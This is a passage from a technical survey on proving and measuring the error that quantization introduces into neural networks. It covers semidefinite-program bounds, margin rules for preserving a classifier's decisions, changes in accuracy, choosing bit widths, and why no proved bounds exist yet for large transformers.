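is negative semidefinite, which means that it has no positive eigenvalue. Its determinant is −(λ/2 − 1)², and a negative determinant would mean one positive eigenvalue, so λ must be 2. A semidefinite program automates this search. It looks for the smallest bound for which some set of multipliers makes the matrix negative semidefinite.

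For a whole network, the matrix has a row and a column for every input and every hidden neuron of both networks, plus one for the constant terms. Li and colleagues describe each ReLU by three constraints: its output is never negative, it is never less than its input, and it always equals either zero or the input. They also multiply constraints on different neurons, which links the neurons of the two networks. The inequality (d − c)c ≥ 0 follows from these products. Further inequalities describe the input box and the rounding of the input. The program minimizes a weighted sum of γ and the other coefficients in their bound, which can vary with the input.

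The quantized weights are constants in the optimization problem, so they need no inequalities. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as covering full quantization, but Li and colleagues say that it omits the rounding of hidden values. Zhang and colleagues also assume that no number is large enough to be clamped.

The method is sound because the inequalities hold for every real input, but it isn't complete because they also allow values that the networks never produce. In the one-neuron case, the inequalities allow c to be anything from 0 to d, and the worst of these values, c = d, does occur. In a larger network, the inequalities can allow each neuron to take the value that is worst for the bound, even if no single input produces all those values together.

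### How loose and how slow it is

The random quantized networks for which Li and colleagues reported average coefficients have ten neurons in each hidden layer and steps of 0.25. For the same networks, they compared the bound with the actual error at 100 evenly spaced inputs. Their appendix gives the looseness as the natural logarithm of a ratio of squared quantities. (The printed formula has the ratio upside down, since the values in the tables are positive.) Converted to ratios of the bound to the error itself, the averages are:

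| Hidden layers | Ratio at a typical input | Ratio at the input where the bound is closest | Seconds per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.8 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 7.0 | 88 |

The ratio at the closest input measures looseness better than the ratio at a typical input, which includes inputs where the error happens to be near zero and any single bound would look loose. These bounds vary little across the region, so the input where the bound is closest to the error is usually near the one with the worst-case error. The bound is therefore roughly 1.5 times the worst-case error with one hidden layer and 7 times with four.

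The ratios were similar for pairs of unrelated random networks, at 1.7 with one layer and 8.3 with four. The similarity between a network and its quantized copy apparently does little to tighten the program's bound, at least with steps as coarse as 0.25. In a separate test with two hidden layers, Li and colleagues found that the bound and the actual error fell at similar rates as the steps became finer. The bound is therefore somewhat useful for comparing numbers of bits, unlike the bound from subtracting output ranges, which often rose with more bits.

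The running time is of order n⁶ and the memory of order n⁴, where n is the number of neurons. The measured times are approaching this rate. Going from 30 to 40 neurons multiplied the time by 4.4, which is between n⁵ and n⁶ growth. If the time grew as n⁶ beyond 40 neurons, an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons would take about six months. Li and colleagues hope that newer semidefinite solvers, which need less memory, will handle larger networks.

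### Choosing a method

If the region is a grid with few enough points, enumeration is the best choice because it is exact and hard to get wrong. For larger regions, it makes sense to start with layer-by-layer analysis, which takes seconds or minutes, and use a mixed-integer solver only for the bounds that the analysis fails to prove. With weight-only quantization and few inputs, splitting the region at the ReLUs can give the exact worst-case error if the software can handle very thin pieces. The semidefinite program suits very small networks with continuous inputs, especially when a bound that varies with the input is useful.

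The sizes below are the number of hidden neurons in one network of the pair. Tests of the difference zonotope used pruned networks, and tests of splitting at each ReLU used retrained or smaller networks.

| Method | Sound | Complete | Largest network shown | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | Yes | Yes, on a finite grid | Any size, but few inputs | Any |
| Symbolic differential analysis (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | No | 4,096 | Full |
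| Separate zonotopes (Debbas and colleagues) | Yes | No | 300, on ACAS Xu | Full |
| Difference zonotope (Teuber and colleagues, 2024) | Yes | No | 300, on ACAS Xu | Weight-only |
| Merged network (Cooke and colleagues) | Yes, with a sound tool | Only with a complete tool | 150 | Weight-only |
| Splitting at each ReLU (Teuber and colleagues, 2021) | Yes | Yes | 300, on ACAS Xu | Weight-only |
| Mixed-integer program (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | 1,024 | Full |
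| Semidefinite program (Li and colleagues) | Yes | No | 40 | Weights, biases and input |

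## What a bound says about decisions and accuracy

An error bound limits how far quantization can move each of a classifier's scores, so the predicted class stays the same whenever the highest score leads every other score by more than twice the bound.

### The margin rule

Suppose every output of f̂ is within ε of the corresponding output of f. At worst, quantization lowers the highest score by ε and raises the second-highest by ε, which reduces the margin between them by 2ε. If the margin at an input exceeds 2ε, both networks therefore assign that input the same class.

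If two classes have scores of 2.0 and 1.8, the margin is 0.2. If ε is 0.09, the higher score stays at or above 1.91 and the lower one at or below 1.89, so the class cannot change. If ε is 0.15, the scores could become 1.85 and 1.95, which would change the class. The class may well stay the same, though, because the actual errors may be smaller than ε or may move both scores in the same direction.

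At a margin of exactly 2ε, a tie is possible, and the predicted class then depends on how the program breaks ties. Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* that the 2ε threshold cannot be lowered if ε is all we know, because for any smaller margin, some combination of errors no larger than ε changes the top class.

The rule also works with the networks swapped, so if f̂'s margin exceeds 2ε, f chooses the same class. A device that runs only the quantized network can therefore check each answer against this threshold as it produces it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the lowest threshold that would work for this check, which is the largest margin with which f̂ chooses a class that f does not. It is never above 2ε and may be far below.

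When a program compares a single output with a fixed threshold, quantization changes the output but not the threshold, so both networks give the same decision if f is more than ε from the threshold. On the nine inputs near (9, 6) in the two-input example, with ties rounded up, f is at least 0.164 and the worst-case error is 0.067. Both networks are therefore above a threshold of 0.09 at all nine inputs. With a threshold of 0.2, they disagree at the three inputs with a = 10, where f is between 0.212 and 0.220 but f̂ is 0.1875.

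The same reasoning can give the number of bits a classifier needs. *Understanding the Energy and Precision Requirements for Online Learning* (2016) does this for a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum and checks its sign. The weights are scaled so that the sum is at least 1 in size for every input outside a narrow band around the decision boundary. With N input values, B_X bits for each of them and B_F bits for each weight, rounding cannot change the sign for those inputs if

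√N·‖w‖·2^(−B_X) + √N·‖x‖·2^(−B_F) + 2^(−B_F) < 1.

The three terms account for rounding the inputs, the weights and the bias. For 16 input values, with ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ both equal to 2 and 8-bit weights, the left side is 0.54 with 4-bit inputs and 1.04 with 3-bit inputs. So 4 bits are enough for the inputs, but 3 bits are not guaranteed to be.

### A separate interval for each output

A single ε treats every output as if it had the largest error in either direction. Most of the methods in the previous sections produce an interval for each output, which gives a sharper rule. If quantization changes score i by at least lᵢ and at most uᵢ, class k stays on top when

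f_k + l_k > f_j + u_j for every other class j.

Suppose the error in the score of 2.0 lies between −0.15 and 0.02, and the error in the score of 1.8 lies between −0.15 and 0.03. The margin rule must use the largest absolute error, ε = 0.15, and so cannot guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. The separate intervals do guarantee it, because the higher score stays at or above 1.85 and the lower one at or below 1.83.

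Even separate intervals can be too cautious, because only differences between errors matter. As Zhou and colleagues point out, an error that moves every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged, however large it is. If quantization shifts both scores together by anything from −0.5 to 0.5, the separate intervals allow the top score to fall to 1.5 while the other rises to 2.3, although the gap between them never changes. Bounding e_j − e_k directly is therefore better, and can be done by adding a final layer that subtracts one score from the other before the analysis starts. With ten classes and a known top class, this means bounding nine differences.

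An error bound on only the predicted class's score does not guarantee that the quantized network makes the same decision. Suppose the predicted class scores 2.0, with an error bound of 0.06, and another class scores 1.8. Quantization may lower the first score to 1.95 and raise the second to 2.1, which changes the decision. QEBVerif checks only the predicted class's score for classifiers, and Teuber and colleagues found that NeuroDiff also checks only one output.

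### Proving that the class stays the same

Instead of bounding the difference in scores, one can prove that the two networks choose the same class at every input in the region. This property is called top-class equivalence (Teuber and colleagues write "Top-1 equivalence"). A small error bound doesn't guarantee it, because an error of 0.01 can reverse a near-tie. Two networks can also be top-class equivalent with a large error, since adding 5 to every score doesn't change the chosen class. In their MNIST tests, Teuber and colleagues found regions where one property held and the other did not. They also prove that checking top-class equivalence is coNP-complete, so it is no easier in the worst case than checking an error bound.

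The tool encloses the outputs of both networks in zonotopes and solves a linear program for each ordered pair of classes k and j. Each program maximizes f̂_j − f̂_k over the inputs that f assigns to class k. If no pair gives a positive value, the networks agree throughout the region. Otherwise the tool tests the suspected counterexample and, if it is false, splits the region.

Tracking the difference between the networks, which helps so much with error bounds, does not help here. The reason is visible in the equation

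f̂_k − f̂_j = (f_k − f_j) + (e_k − e_j).

Where f barely prefers class k, the first bracket is almost zero. The difference zonotope can then prove that f̂ agrees only if it rules out negative values of e_k − e_j, and it usually allows both signs. The proof must use the zonotope for f̂ itself, so computing the difference only takes time away from splitting the region. On two sets of MNIST questions, the tool proved 1,401 and 885 cases with the difference zonotope and 1,433 and 895 without it. On questions that both versions solved, the difference zonotope made the median run about 25% slower.

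Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, which requires agreement only where f is confident. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the top class has a probability of at least δ, every other class has at most 1 − δ. The ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between their scores, so the margin must be at least

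ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

Now the first bracket in the equation is at least this large, and a limited negative error no longer matters. Together with the margin rule, the formula converts a confidence level into the error bound it requires:

| Confidence of f | Margin is at least | Error bound that guarantees the class (rounded down) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | None |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.09 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.29 |
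| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.45 |
| 99.99999% | 16.1 | 8.05 |

With more than two classes, the margin condition also admits some inputs below the required confidence. For example, with five classes and δ = 0.9, the top class can have a probability of only 69%. The proof then covers more inputs than it needs to, and the tool can return counterexamples that don't meet the confidence requirement. The tool at first returned such invalid counterexamples for 62 of the 1,600 questions about particle jets. Further search found a valid counterexample for 52 of those 62.

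The difference zonotope does help with this property. For one small jet classifier with a tenth of its neurons removed, it let the tool prove agreement at 90% confidence in 300 seconds. Without it, the tool used four times as many splits and had covered only 19% of the region when it ran out of time after 10 minutes. At 99% confidence, the difference zonotope made the tool up to 677 times faster. On the networks that classify rice, it let the tool prove 37 more cases for networks that were only pruned and 8 more for those retrained afterwards. Leaving it out let the tool prove only one case that it otherwise missed.

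The difference zonotope helps less towards both ends of the confidence scale. At 50%, the property is ordinary top-class equivalence. At 99.99999%, so few inputs remain that the simpler method is enough, and it proved the property in three jet questions where the version with the difference zonotope did not.

### From margins to accuracy

The margin rule also limits how much accuracy can change. Wherever the two networks give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only changed answers can affect accuracy. If ε holds at every input in a dataset, the answer can change only at inputs whose margin is 2ε or less. Therefore

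|accuracy of f̂ − accuracy of f| ≤ share of changed answers ≤ share of inputs with margin ≤ 2ε.

*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) makes the same argument with class probabilities instead of scores.

Suppose f classifies 98% of 1,000 images correctly, and 30 images have margins of 2ε or less. Quantization can change the predicted class only on those 30, so the accuracy of f̂ is at least 95%. The labels of those images can tighten this bound. If f is right on 18 of them and wrong on 12, f̂ can lose at most 18 correct answers and gain at most 12, so its accuracy lies between 96.2% and 99.2%.

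This inequality is more useful for new inputs than for a test set that both networks have already processed, where we can count the changed answers directly. We can estimate the share of new inputs with small margins by running f alone on unlabelled data. The estimate applies to every quantized version with the same error bound, provided the bound holds at the new inputs.

### Changed answers at equal accuracy

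The converse fails: two networks can have equal accuracy and still disagree on many inputs. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on running language models at 4 bits, gives the relation

change in accuracy = (answers corrected − answers spoiled) / number of inputs.

If quantization changes 100 correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 100 others, accuracy stays the same even though 200 answers have changed. A change from one wrong class to another doesn't affect accuracy either.

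Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, counted changed answers for four image classifiers. Rane converted each one with the documented settings of up to four common deployment tools and compared the answers on 7,854 images with the original's. Conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic reproduced every answer. Of the 14 main 8-bit conversions, ten failed Rane's test for unchanged accuracy, some of them badly. The other four kept their accuracy to within one percentage point, but all of them changed more than 2% of the answers:

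| Network | Conversion tool | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |

In the ONNX Runtime case, quantization changed the predicted class of about 320 of the 7,854 images (4.07%). It corrected 102 wrong predictions and made 114 correct ones wrong, a net loss of 12 correct predictions. The remaining 104 or so images must have moved from one wrong class to another.

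The changes occurred mostly on images with small margins, as the margin rule would predict. In a typical case, the original ResNet-50 gave an image a probability of 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel, and the quantized version chose cocker spaniel. For DeiT tiny with LiteRT, 84% of the changed answers were among the tenth of images with the smallest margins. Rane also picked 200 low-margin training images before any conversion and used them as a test. At least one answer on these images changed in each of the 40 conversions that changed 0.5% or more of the answers on the main set. With 200 random images, no answers changed in about 5% of these conversions.

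Which answers change also depends on the sample images used to set the quantization ranges. Two ONNX Runtime builds of ResNet-50 that used different samples of 256 images disagreed on 3.44% of inputs. An error bound proved for one build therefore doesn't carry over to a rebuild with new sample images.

Zhou and colleagues found similar rates when they quantized only the weights of two image classifiers to 4 bits. On average over 21 tasks, 6.2% of the smaller network's answers and 2.9% of the larger network's answers changed. When they used the same networks to search for the most similar image, the top result changed for 45.5% and 42.1% of queries, respectively. Quantization changed the scores by similar amounts in both uses, but the margins were much smaller in search. Training a classifier separates the correct class from every other class, whereas training for search separates an item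 only from a sample of the others.

Large language models show the same pattern. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), quantizing a 27-billion-parameter model to 4 bits changed 3.20% of its decisions with no measurable change in accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) suggests why the changes tend to cancel. Correct answers outnumber wrong ones, but they usually have larger margins, so quantization changes a smaller share of them.

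When no proved ε is available, Zhou and colleagues set the threshold for f̂'s margin by measurement. They run both networks on unlabelled sample inputs, record how much quantization changes the relevant score differences, and choose a threshold that only a small share α of those changes exceed. For a new input from the same source, the probability that f̂'s margin exceeds the threshold but its answer differs from f's is at most α. This guarantee allows exceptions and doesn't hold for inputs of a different kind, but the measured threshold accepts far more answers than one based on 2ε.

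### Accuracy and proved bounds for the same networks

Zhang and colleagues report both accuracy and error intervals for their MNIST networks. The accuracies cover the whole test set. The widths are averages from symbolic differential analysis over boxes of radius 3 around 30 images:

| Hidden layers | Original accuracy | 4-bit accuracy | 4-bit width | 8-bit accuracy | 8-bit width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
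| 1 of 100 neurons | 96.92% | 96.38% | 3.14 | 96.77% | 1.02 |
| 2 of 100 | 97.07% | 96.01% | 7.11 | 97.00% | 2.14 |
| 3 of 100 | 96.71% | 95.53% | 14.9 | 96.59% | 3.48 |
| 2 of 512 | 97.36% | 96.69% | 11.1 | 97.35% | 2.39 |
| 4 of 1,024 | 97.97% | 97.71% | 50.3 | 98.01% | 6.20 |

The largest network has by far the widest interval at 4 bits but loses the least accuracy, only 0.26 points. Its interval is 50.3 wide, so the error bound is at least 25. Even if that bound held for all ten scores, it would guarantee an unchanged decision only when the margin is above 50. Such a margin corresponds to a confidence within about 10⁻²² of 100%, so in practice the bound guarantees no decisions.

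The 0.26-point loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the worst-case error is small, because accuracy is measured at one point per image, while the interval covers the whole box around that point. Many answers could also have changed despite this small loss, and large errors can leave an answer unchanged if they shift all the scores together.

Still, much of the 50.3 is probably looseness. On the ACAS Xu network at 4 bits and radius 3, the average width was 0.70 with subtraction and 145.7 with the symbolic method, so at least 99.5% of the symbolic width was looseness. At the two smallest radii on ACAS Xu, the constrained zonotopes of Debbas and colleagues were on average about 70–85% narrower than the symbolic intervals, so at least that share of the symbolic width was looseness too. There is no such comparison for the large MNIST network, because subtraction gives an even wider interval of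 140.4.

The trend with the number of bits is harder to interpret. Going from 4 to 6 bits makes the steps four times finer, and the width of the largest network's interval also falls by a factor of four, to 12.67, so most of the 4-bit width comes from coarse rounding. But the method allows for rounding errors that all push the output in the worst direction. Because that allowance shrinks with the step size just as real errors do, the trend doesn't show how much of the width comes from errors that actually occur.

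An exact solver could separate the two, but the solver tests left out this network. For the network with three layers of 100 neurons, the faster layer-by-layer analysis proved only 1 of 150 bounds at 4 bits, and the solver with difference constraints settled 84 more. Those 84 include counterexamples, so we can't tell how many were true bounds that the layer-by-layer analysis had missed.

I think the bound's looseness probably accounts for most of the 50.3, but no published experiment measures its share. Searching the boxes for inputs with large errors would at least give a lower limit on the worst-case error.

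### Error and robustness

Zhang and colleagues suspect that quantization error and robustness are correlated, based on results from the network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, using boxes of radius 3, 5 and 7 around the same 30 images. As the boxes grew, the 8-bit version stayed robust and its errors hardly changed, while the 4-bit version became less robust and its errors increased significantly. They suggest that with few bits, a small change in the input can push a hidden value across a rounding threshold, so its rounded value can jump by a whole step.

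The evidence is weak because it comes from two versions of one network and because the trend with radius is partly guaranteed. Enlarging a box can never reduce its worst-case error or make a network robust if it was not robust on the smaller box. A better test would hold the radius and the number of bits fixed and check whether the boxes with larger errors are the ones where the class changes. Zhang and colleagues show the two distributions only separately.

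By the margin rule, if f assigns the same class throughout a box, with a margin above 2ε everywhere, then f̂ assigns that class throughout the box too. A small error bound on all the scores therefore guarantees that the quantized network is robust wherever the original is robust by a large enough margin.

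## What to do when the bound is too large

A bound can exceed the required limit because the quantized network's worst-case error exceeds it, or because the analysis overestimates that error. If the error is only overestimated, a tighter analysis may be enough, but otherwise the network has to change.

### Searching for bad inputs

The worst-case error over a region is at least as large as the error at any input in it. For the 49 inputs within three steps of (9, 6) in the two-input example, layer-by-layer analysis gave a bound of 0.197, and the error at (6, 8) is 0.152. A tighter analysis can prove that the error stays within 0.18, but no analysis can prove that it stays within 0.15, as running both networks once at (6, 8) shows.

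A weak search also leaves a wide gap between the largest error found and the bound. Suppose the search starts at some input, repeatedly moves to the neighbour with the largest error, and stops when no neighbour has a larger error. From (9, 6), with ties rounded up, it stops immediately, because the error there is 0.067 and all eight neighbours have smaller errors. From (8, 9), it moves to (7, 9) and then to (6, 8), the true worst case. Rounding creates many such local peaks, so it helps to start from many different inputs.

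With hundreds of input variables, there are too many neighbours to try, and a gradient is a better guide. But the output of a fully quantized network changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual workaround in training, the straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. A search can use the same estimator, as long as each error it finds is checked by running the real quantized network. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added gradient-based search and bound propagation to an exact integer-programming method, which made verification more efficient.

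If the search finds nothing above the limit, the next step is to improve the analysis by splitting the region, intersecting the intervals from two methods or running an exact solver. In *Parallel Verification for delta-Equivalence of Neural Network Quantization*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) split the verification problem, partly by output, and check the parts in parallel. Splitting by output loses no precision under the max norm, because the bound holds if and only if it holds for each output. They report proving many cases otherwise considered infeasible.

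### Adding bits layer by layer

If the errors are real, the simplest change is to use more bits, and the bound can show where. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* writes a bound as a sum with one term per layer. Without biases, each term multiplies the largest value that can enter the layer, the change in the layer's weights, and the most that later layers can amplify the result. For the two-input example with only the weights quantized and inputs from 0 to 1, the terms are

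hidden layer: 1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.10
output layer: 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

The output layer contributes more, so it should get extra bits first. However, one extra fractional bit doesn't help, because all six rounded weights stay the same. For example, 1.2 is 9.6 eighths, which rounds to 10 eighths, or 1.25 again. Two extra bits reduce the error in every weight from 0.05 to 0.0125. The bound therefore has to be recomputed with the actual rounded weights, because an extra bit doesn't always halve it.

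| Layers given two extra bits per weight | Extra bits stored | Bound from the sum | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.250 | 0.120 |
| Hidden | 8 | 0.175 | 0.063 |
| Output | 4 | 0.138 | 0.062 |
| Both | 12 | 0.063 | 0.028 |

The sum identifies the right layer but overstates the difference. The output layer's main advantage is that it has half as many weights to store.

### Letting a solver choose the formats

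Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, start from the error limit and search for the cheapest number formats that meet it. Their tool, Aster, handles networks that output continuous values, such as steering commands. It tracks the error through each layer with the rule

new error = (largest row sum of absolute weights) × (old error) + 2^−p + 2^−q,

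where p is the number of fractional bits in the weighted sum and q the number after adding the bias. The last two terms are full steps because Aster truncates. It gives the weights enough bits to keep each weighted sum accurate to 2^−p.

Their small worked example has two exact inputs, two hidden neurons and an output layer with a row sum of 0.3. For an error limit of 0.1, the condition is

0.3 × (2^−p₁ + 2^−q₁) + 2^−p₂ + 2^−q₂ ≤ 0.1.

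The paper prints 0.35, the first layer's row sum, which is a safe mistake here. If each format can have 4 to 8 fractional bits, p₁ = p₂ = 4, q₁ = 5 and q₂ = 7 minimize the paper's cost formula. The weighted sums get the fewest bits because their contribution to the formula grows with the number of weights, while adding a bias contributes little. The term 2^−p is not linear in p, so Aster gives the mixed-integer solver one binary variable for each possible number of bits and requires exactly one of them to equal 1.

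Lohar and colleagues tested Aster on 18 controllers with between 60 and 44,545 weights and biases. With 20 fractional bits for the inputs, it found formats for 11 controllers at an error limit of 0.001 and for 6 at 0.00001. With 32 fractional bits, it found formats for 15 and 14 controllers at those same limits. Input precision matters a great deal because input errors pass through every layer.

For a car controller with 500 hidden neurons and an error limit of 0.001, Aster chose widths from 18 to 34 bits in just under 50 seconds, while an earlier tool, Daisy, took more than 2.7 hours. On a programmable chip, Aster's version ran in 27 clock cycles, compared with 178 for Daisy's. These widths are far above the 4 or 8 bits common elsewhere, partly because the limit is strict and partly because Aster's analysis assumes that all errors add up in the worst direction. Lohar and colleagues acknowledge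 that the analysis is sometimes unnecessarily conservative inside the weighted sums. Overestimating the error in this way can lead to wider numbers, and so more hardware, than the limit requires.

When Aster finds no format that works, one may still exist. It failed on three controllers at every setting because the ranges it computed grew to around a billion. For one of them, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, narrowing one input from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129] let Aster find a solution in 16 seconds. Splitting the input region could help in such cases, but the device needs one set of formats that works for all the parts.

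*Fixed-Point Code Synthesis For Neural Networks* (2022) describes a similar tool that chooses the number of fractional bits for each neuron, whereas Aster uses the same formats throughout a layer. The user sets an error threshold and a data type of 8, 16 or 32 bits, and the tool generates C code.

### The fewest bits that preserve a property

Sometimes the error matters only because it could break a property already proved for the original network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Quantization Strategy Synthesis for Neural Networks*, choose bit widths that preserve the property directly. Their tool, Quadapter, covers weight-only quantization and works in two passes:

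1. Starting from the acceptable outputs, it goes backwards through the original network. At each layer it computes a set of values from which the remaining layers are certain to produce an acceptable output.
2. It then goes forwards, giving each layer the fewest bits for which all the values the layer can produce stay inside its safe set.

The method was tested on MNIST networks, using boxes of radius 1 to 5 around 50 images, which gave 250 tasks per network. The original network was provably robust on every box. The strict version of the method often needed many bits in the first layers, so a relaxed version was also tried. The relaxed version lets a quarter of the neurons in each layer except the last leave their safe sets. It is still sound because the check on the final outputs remains strict.

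| Hidden layers | Original accuracy | Strict: solved | Bits per layer | Accuracy | Relaxed: solved | Bits per layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 97.79% | 250 | 6, 3 | 95.57% | 250 | 4, 4 | 96.59% |
| 2 of 100 | 97.63% | 248 | 8, 6, 3 | 94.11% | 249 | 5, 4, 4 | 96.35% |
| 3 of 100 | 97.39% | 175 | 11, 9, 6, 3 | 95.47% | 208 | 8, 5, 4, 4 | 96.08% |
| 2 of 512 | 98.17% | 228 | 8, 6, 3 | 94.48% | 227 | 4, 4, 4 | 96.97% |

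The drop from 8 bits to 4 in the first layer of the widest network suggests that much of the apparent sensitivity of early layers came from looseness in the safe sets. A higher minimum number of fractional bits probably also contributed to the accuracy gain, since the relaxed version required at least two everywhere and the strict version required only one.

Each task concerns a single box, so the bit widths found for it may not keep the network robust around all 50 images. Taking the largest width found for each layer may not be safe either, because errors that cancelled at a coarser setting may no longer cancel at a finer one. The combined choice has to be checked on every box. Quadapter's certificate also contains no ε, so it doesn't limit how far the scores can move.

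*CEG4N* (2022) takes the more direct approach of guessing the bit widths, checking them, and using any counterexample to improve the guess. The repeated checks can be slow. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that one such method, which checks whether the original and quantized networks choose the same class, takes 20 minutes on networks with 100 neurons.

### One bound for every quantization

The bounds so far each apply to one quantized network and need a new proof each time the network is rebuilt. *Certifiably Quantisation-Robust training and inference of Neural Networks* (Dang, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the error of every quantized version up to a given coarseness. The bound allows inputs, weights and hidden values to all change by any amount within that limit, and it applies to a finite dataset.

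Each weighted sum is linear in the layer's inputs when the quantized weights are known. If the weights can vary too, the sum contains products of two unknowns, a weight and a hidden value, so Dang and colleagues treat the problem as bilinear optimization. Such problems can have several local maxima, but a solver can still prove an upper bound by bounding each product above and below with linear functions.

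The two-input example shows the price of covering every version. At (0.6, 0.4), the original output is 0.192, and quantizing only the weights gives an error of −0.0295. Now let each weight move by up to half a step, 0.125. The first hidden value can then be anything from 0.515 to 0.765 and the second anything from 0 to 0.025. The largest possible output is

0.425 × 0.765 + 0.825 × 0.025 = 0.346,

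so the error can reach 0.154, five times its size for the weights actually chosen.

This calculation with ranges is called interval bound propagation. It is exact here because each weight appears only once. Its bounds are looser in deeper networks, but it is fast enough to run during training, and Dang and colleagues use it to train networks that tolerate the whole family of quantizations. They tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For several architectures they obtained useful lower limits on accuracy, and this training made the networks significantly more robust to quantization.

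A bound for the whole family still holds after a change of rounding rule or a rebuild with different sample images, which can otherwise change several per cent of a classifier's answers. It doesn't apply if clamping moves a number beyond the limit, as when the weight 2.3 became 1.75. The network also has to tolerate combinations of rounding errors that no real converter would produce. Because the region is a finite dataset, the bound covers only the inputs in that dataset.

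### Robustness without an original

Lechner and colleagues also train with intervals, but their goal is for the quantized network to give the same class everywhere in a box of inputs. They pass the box through the network during training, and rounding the two ends of each interval is enough to account for the network's rounding. They then verify the trained network with a complete method that runs on graphics processors. They note that low precision makes this kind of training difficult.

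Training the quantized network for robustness does not involve the original network f, so it gives no bound on e(x). If the safety requirement concerns only the quantized network's behaviour, that bound is unnecessary and training for robustness may be the better choice. If the existing evidence is about f, such as a safety proof or years of testing, the retrained network still needs to be compared with f.

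### Repairing the network or building a smaller one

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*, retrain a compressed network until its error meets a target. They merge the two networks and compute the set of all differences between their outputs. If it is too large, they take the largest value of f(x) − f̂(x) for each output, call it δ, and retrain the compressed network on the targets

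f̂(x) + δ/α, with α ≥ 1.

They then recompute the differences and repeat until the error meets the target or time runs out. They argue that training directly on f's outputs, though simpler, tends to overfit and lower accuracy.

This rule moves every target by the same amount, which can overshoot. For the 49 inputs, f(x) − f̂(x) runs from −0.002 to 0.152. Suppose α is 2 and retraining only raises every output by 0.076. The differences then run from −0.078 to 0.076, which almost halves the worst-case error. But a second round would raise the outputs by another 0.038 and increase the worst-case error to 0.116. Real retraining changes all the weights, so it may do better. Still, it makes sense to keep the best version found rather than the last. For a quantized network, the new weights also have to be rounded again before the final check.

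The network's size can also change. In *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2024) build a smaller network by choosing its weights to minimize a bound on the worst-case error. They extend the semidefinite program used to bound quantization error by making the smaller network's weights unknown. The program then contains products of unknown weights and unknown multipliers, so it is no longer convex. They restore convexity by fixing the relation between some of the multipliers and treating each remaining product as a single variable. The solver can then find all the weights at once, but it searches fewer networks and gives a looser bound.

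One test replaced a random network of ten hidden neurons with networks of one to nine. The bound was loose but held every time, and it fell steadily as neurons were added. The largest observed error was higher with two neurons than with one, so the suggested procedure computes both numbers for each size, although only the bound can justify a guarantee. In a second test, removing 32 of a network's 56 weights without retraining left a constant output, while the synthesized network's output kept some of the original's shape. Both test networks were tiny, and the new weights were not quantized. Rounding them adds a second error, whose bound has to be added to the first.

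Another option for classifiers is to keep the quantized network as it is and correct changed answers as they occur. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use their margin threshold in a correction system that detects possible disagreements with the original network at run time and eliminates them. The obvious way to correct an answer is to run the original network on that input, which is practical only if the device has room for both networks and low-margin inputs are rare.

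## Large models, where no proved bound is available

The largest network for which the methods above produced an error bound has 4,096 hidden neurons and about 4 million weights. Llama-3.1-70B has nearly 18,000 times as many weights. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to prove an error bound over an input region for a quantized transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Developers rely instead on weaker guarantees and on measurements.

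### Depth matters more than the number of weights

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, computed output bounds on a single graphics card for a network with about a billion weights. The network had only one hidden layer, of 262,144 neurons. Splitting the work between two cards cut the memory needed on each from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB.

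The same split worked badly on deeper networks, because the method had to use plain intervals for some of the hidden values. On a network with six layers of 256 neurons, this moved the bounds by up to 792. *LAMP* (2026), a paper on running language models at mixed precision, notes that worst-case bounds on rounding error grow exponentially with depth. Llama-3.1-8B is much deeper than the six-layer network, with 32 blocks that each contain an attention layer and a feed-forward layer.

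Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The competition's benchmarks include a vision transformer, but their networks are far smaller than a modern language model. The standard file format for verification problems gained support for declaring several networks only in 2026, which makes it easier to specify problems that involve both f and f̂.

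### Attention and normalization

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of every token so far to get a score for each, and uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the values. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the usual matrix form,

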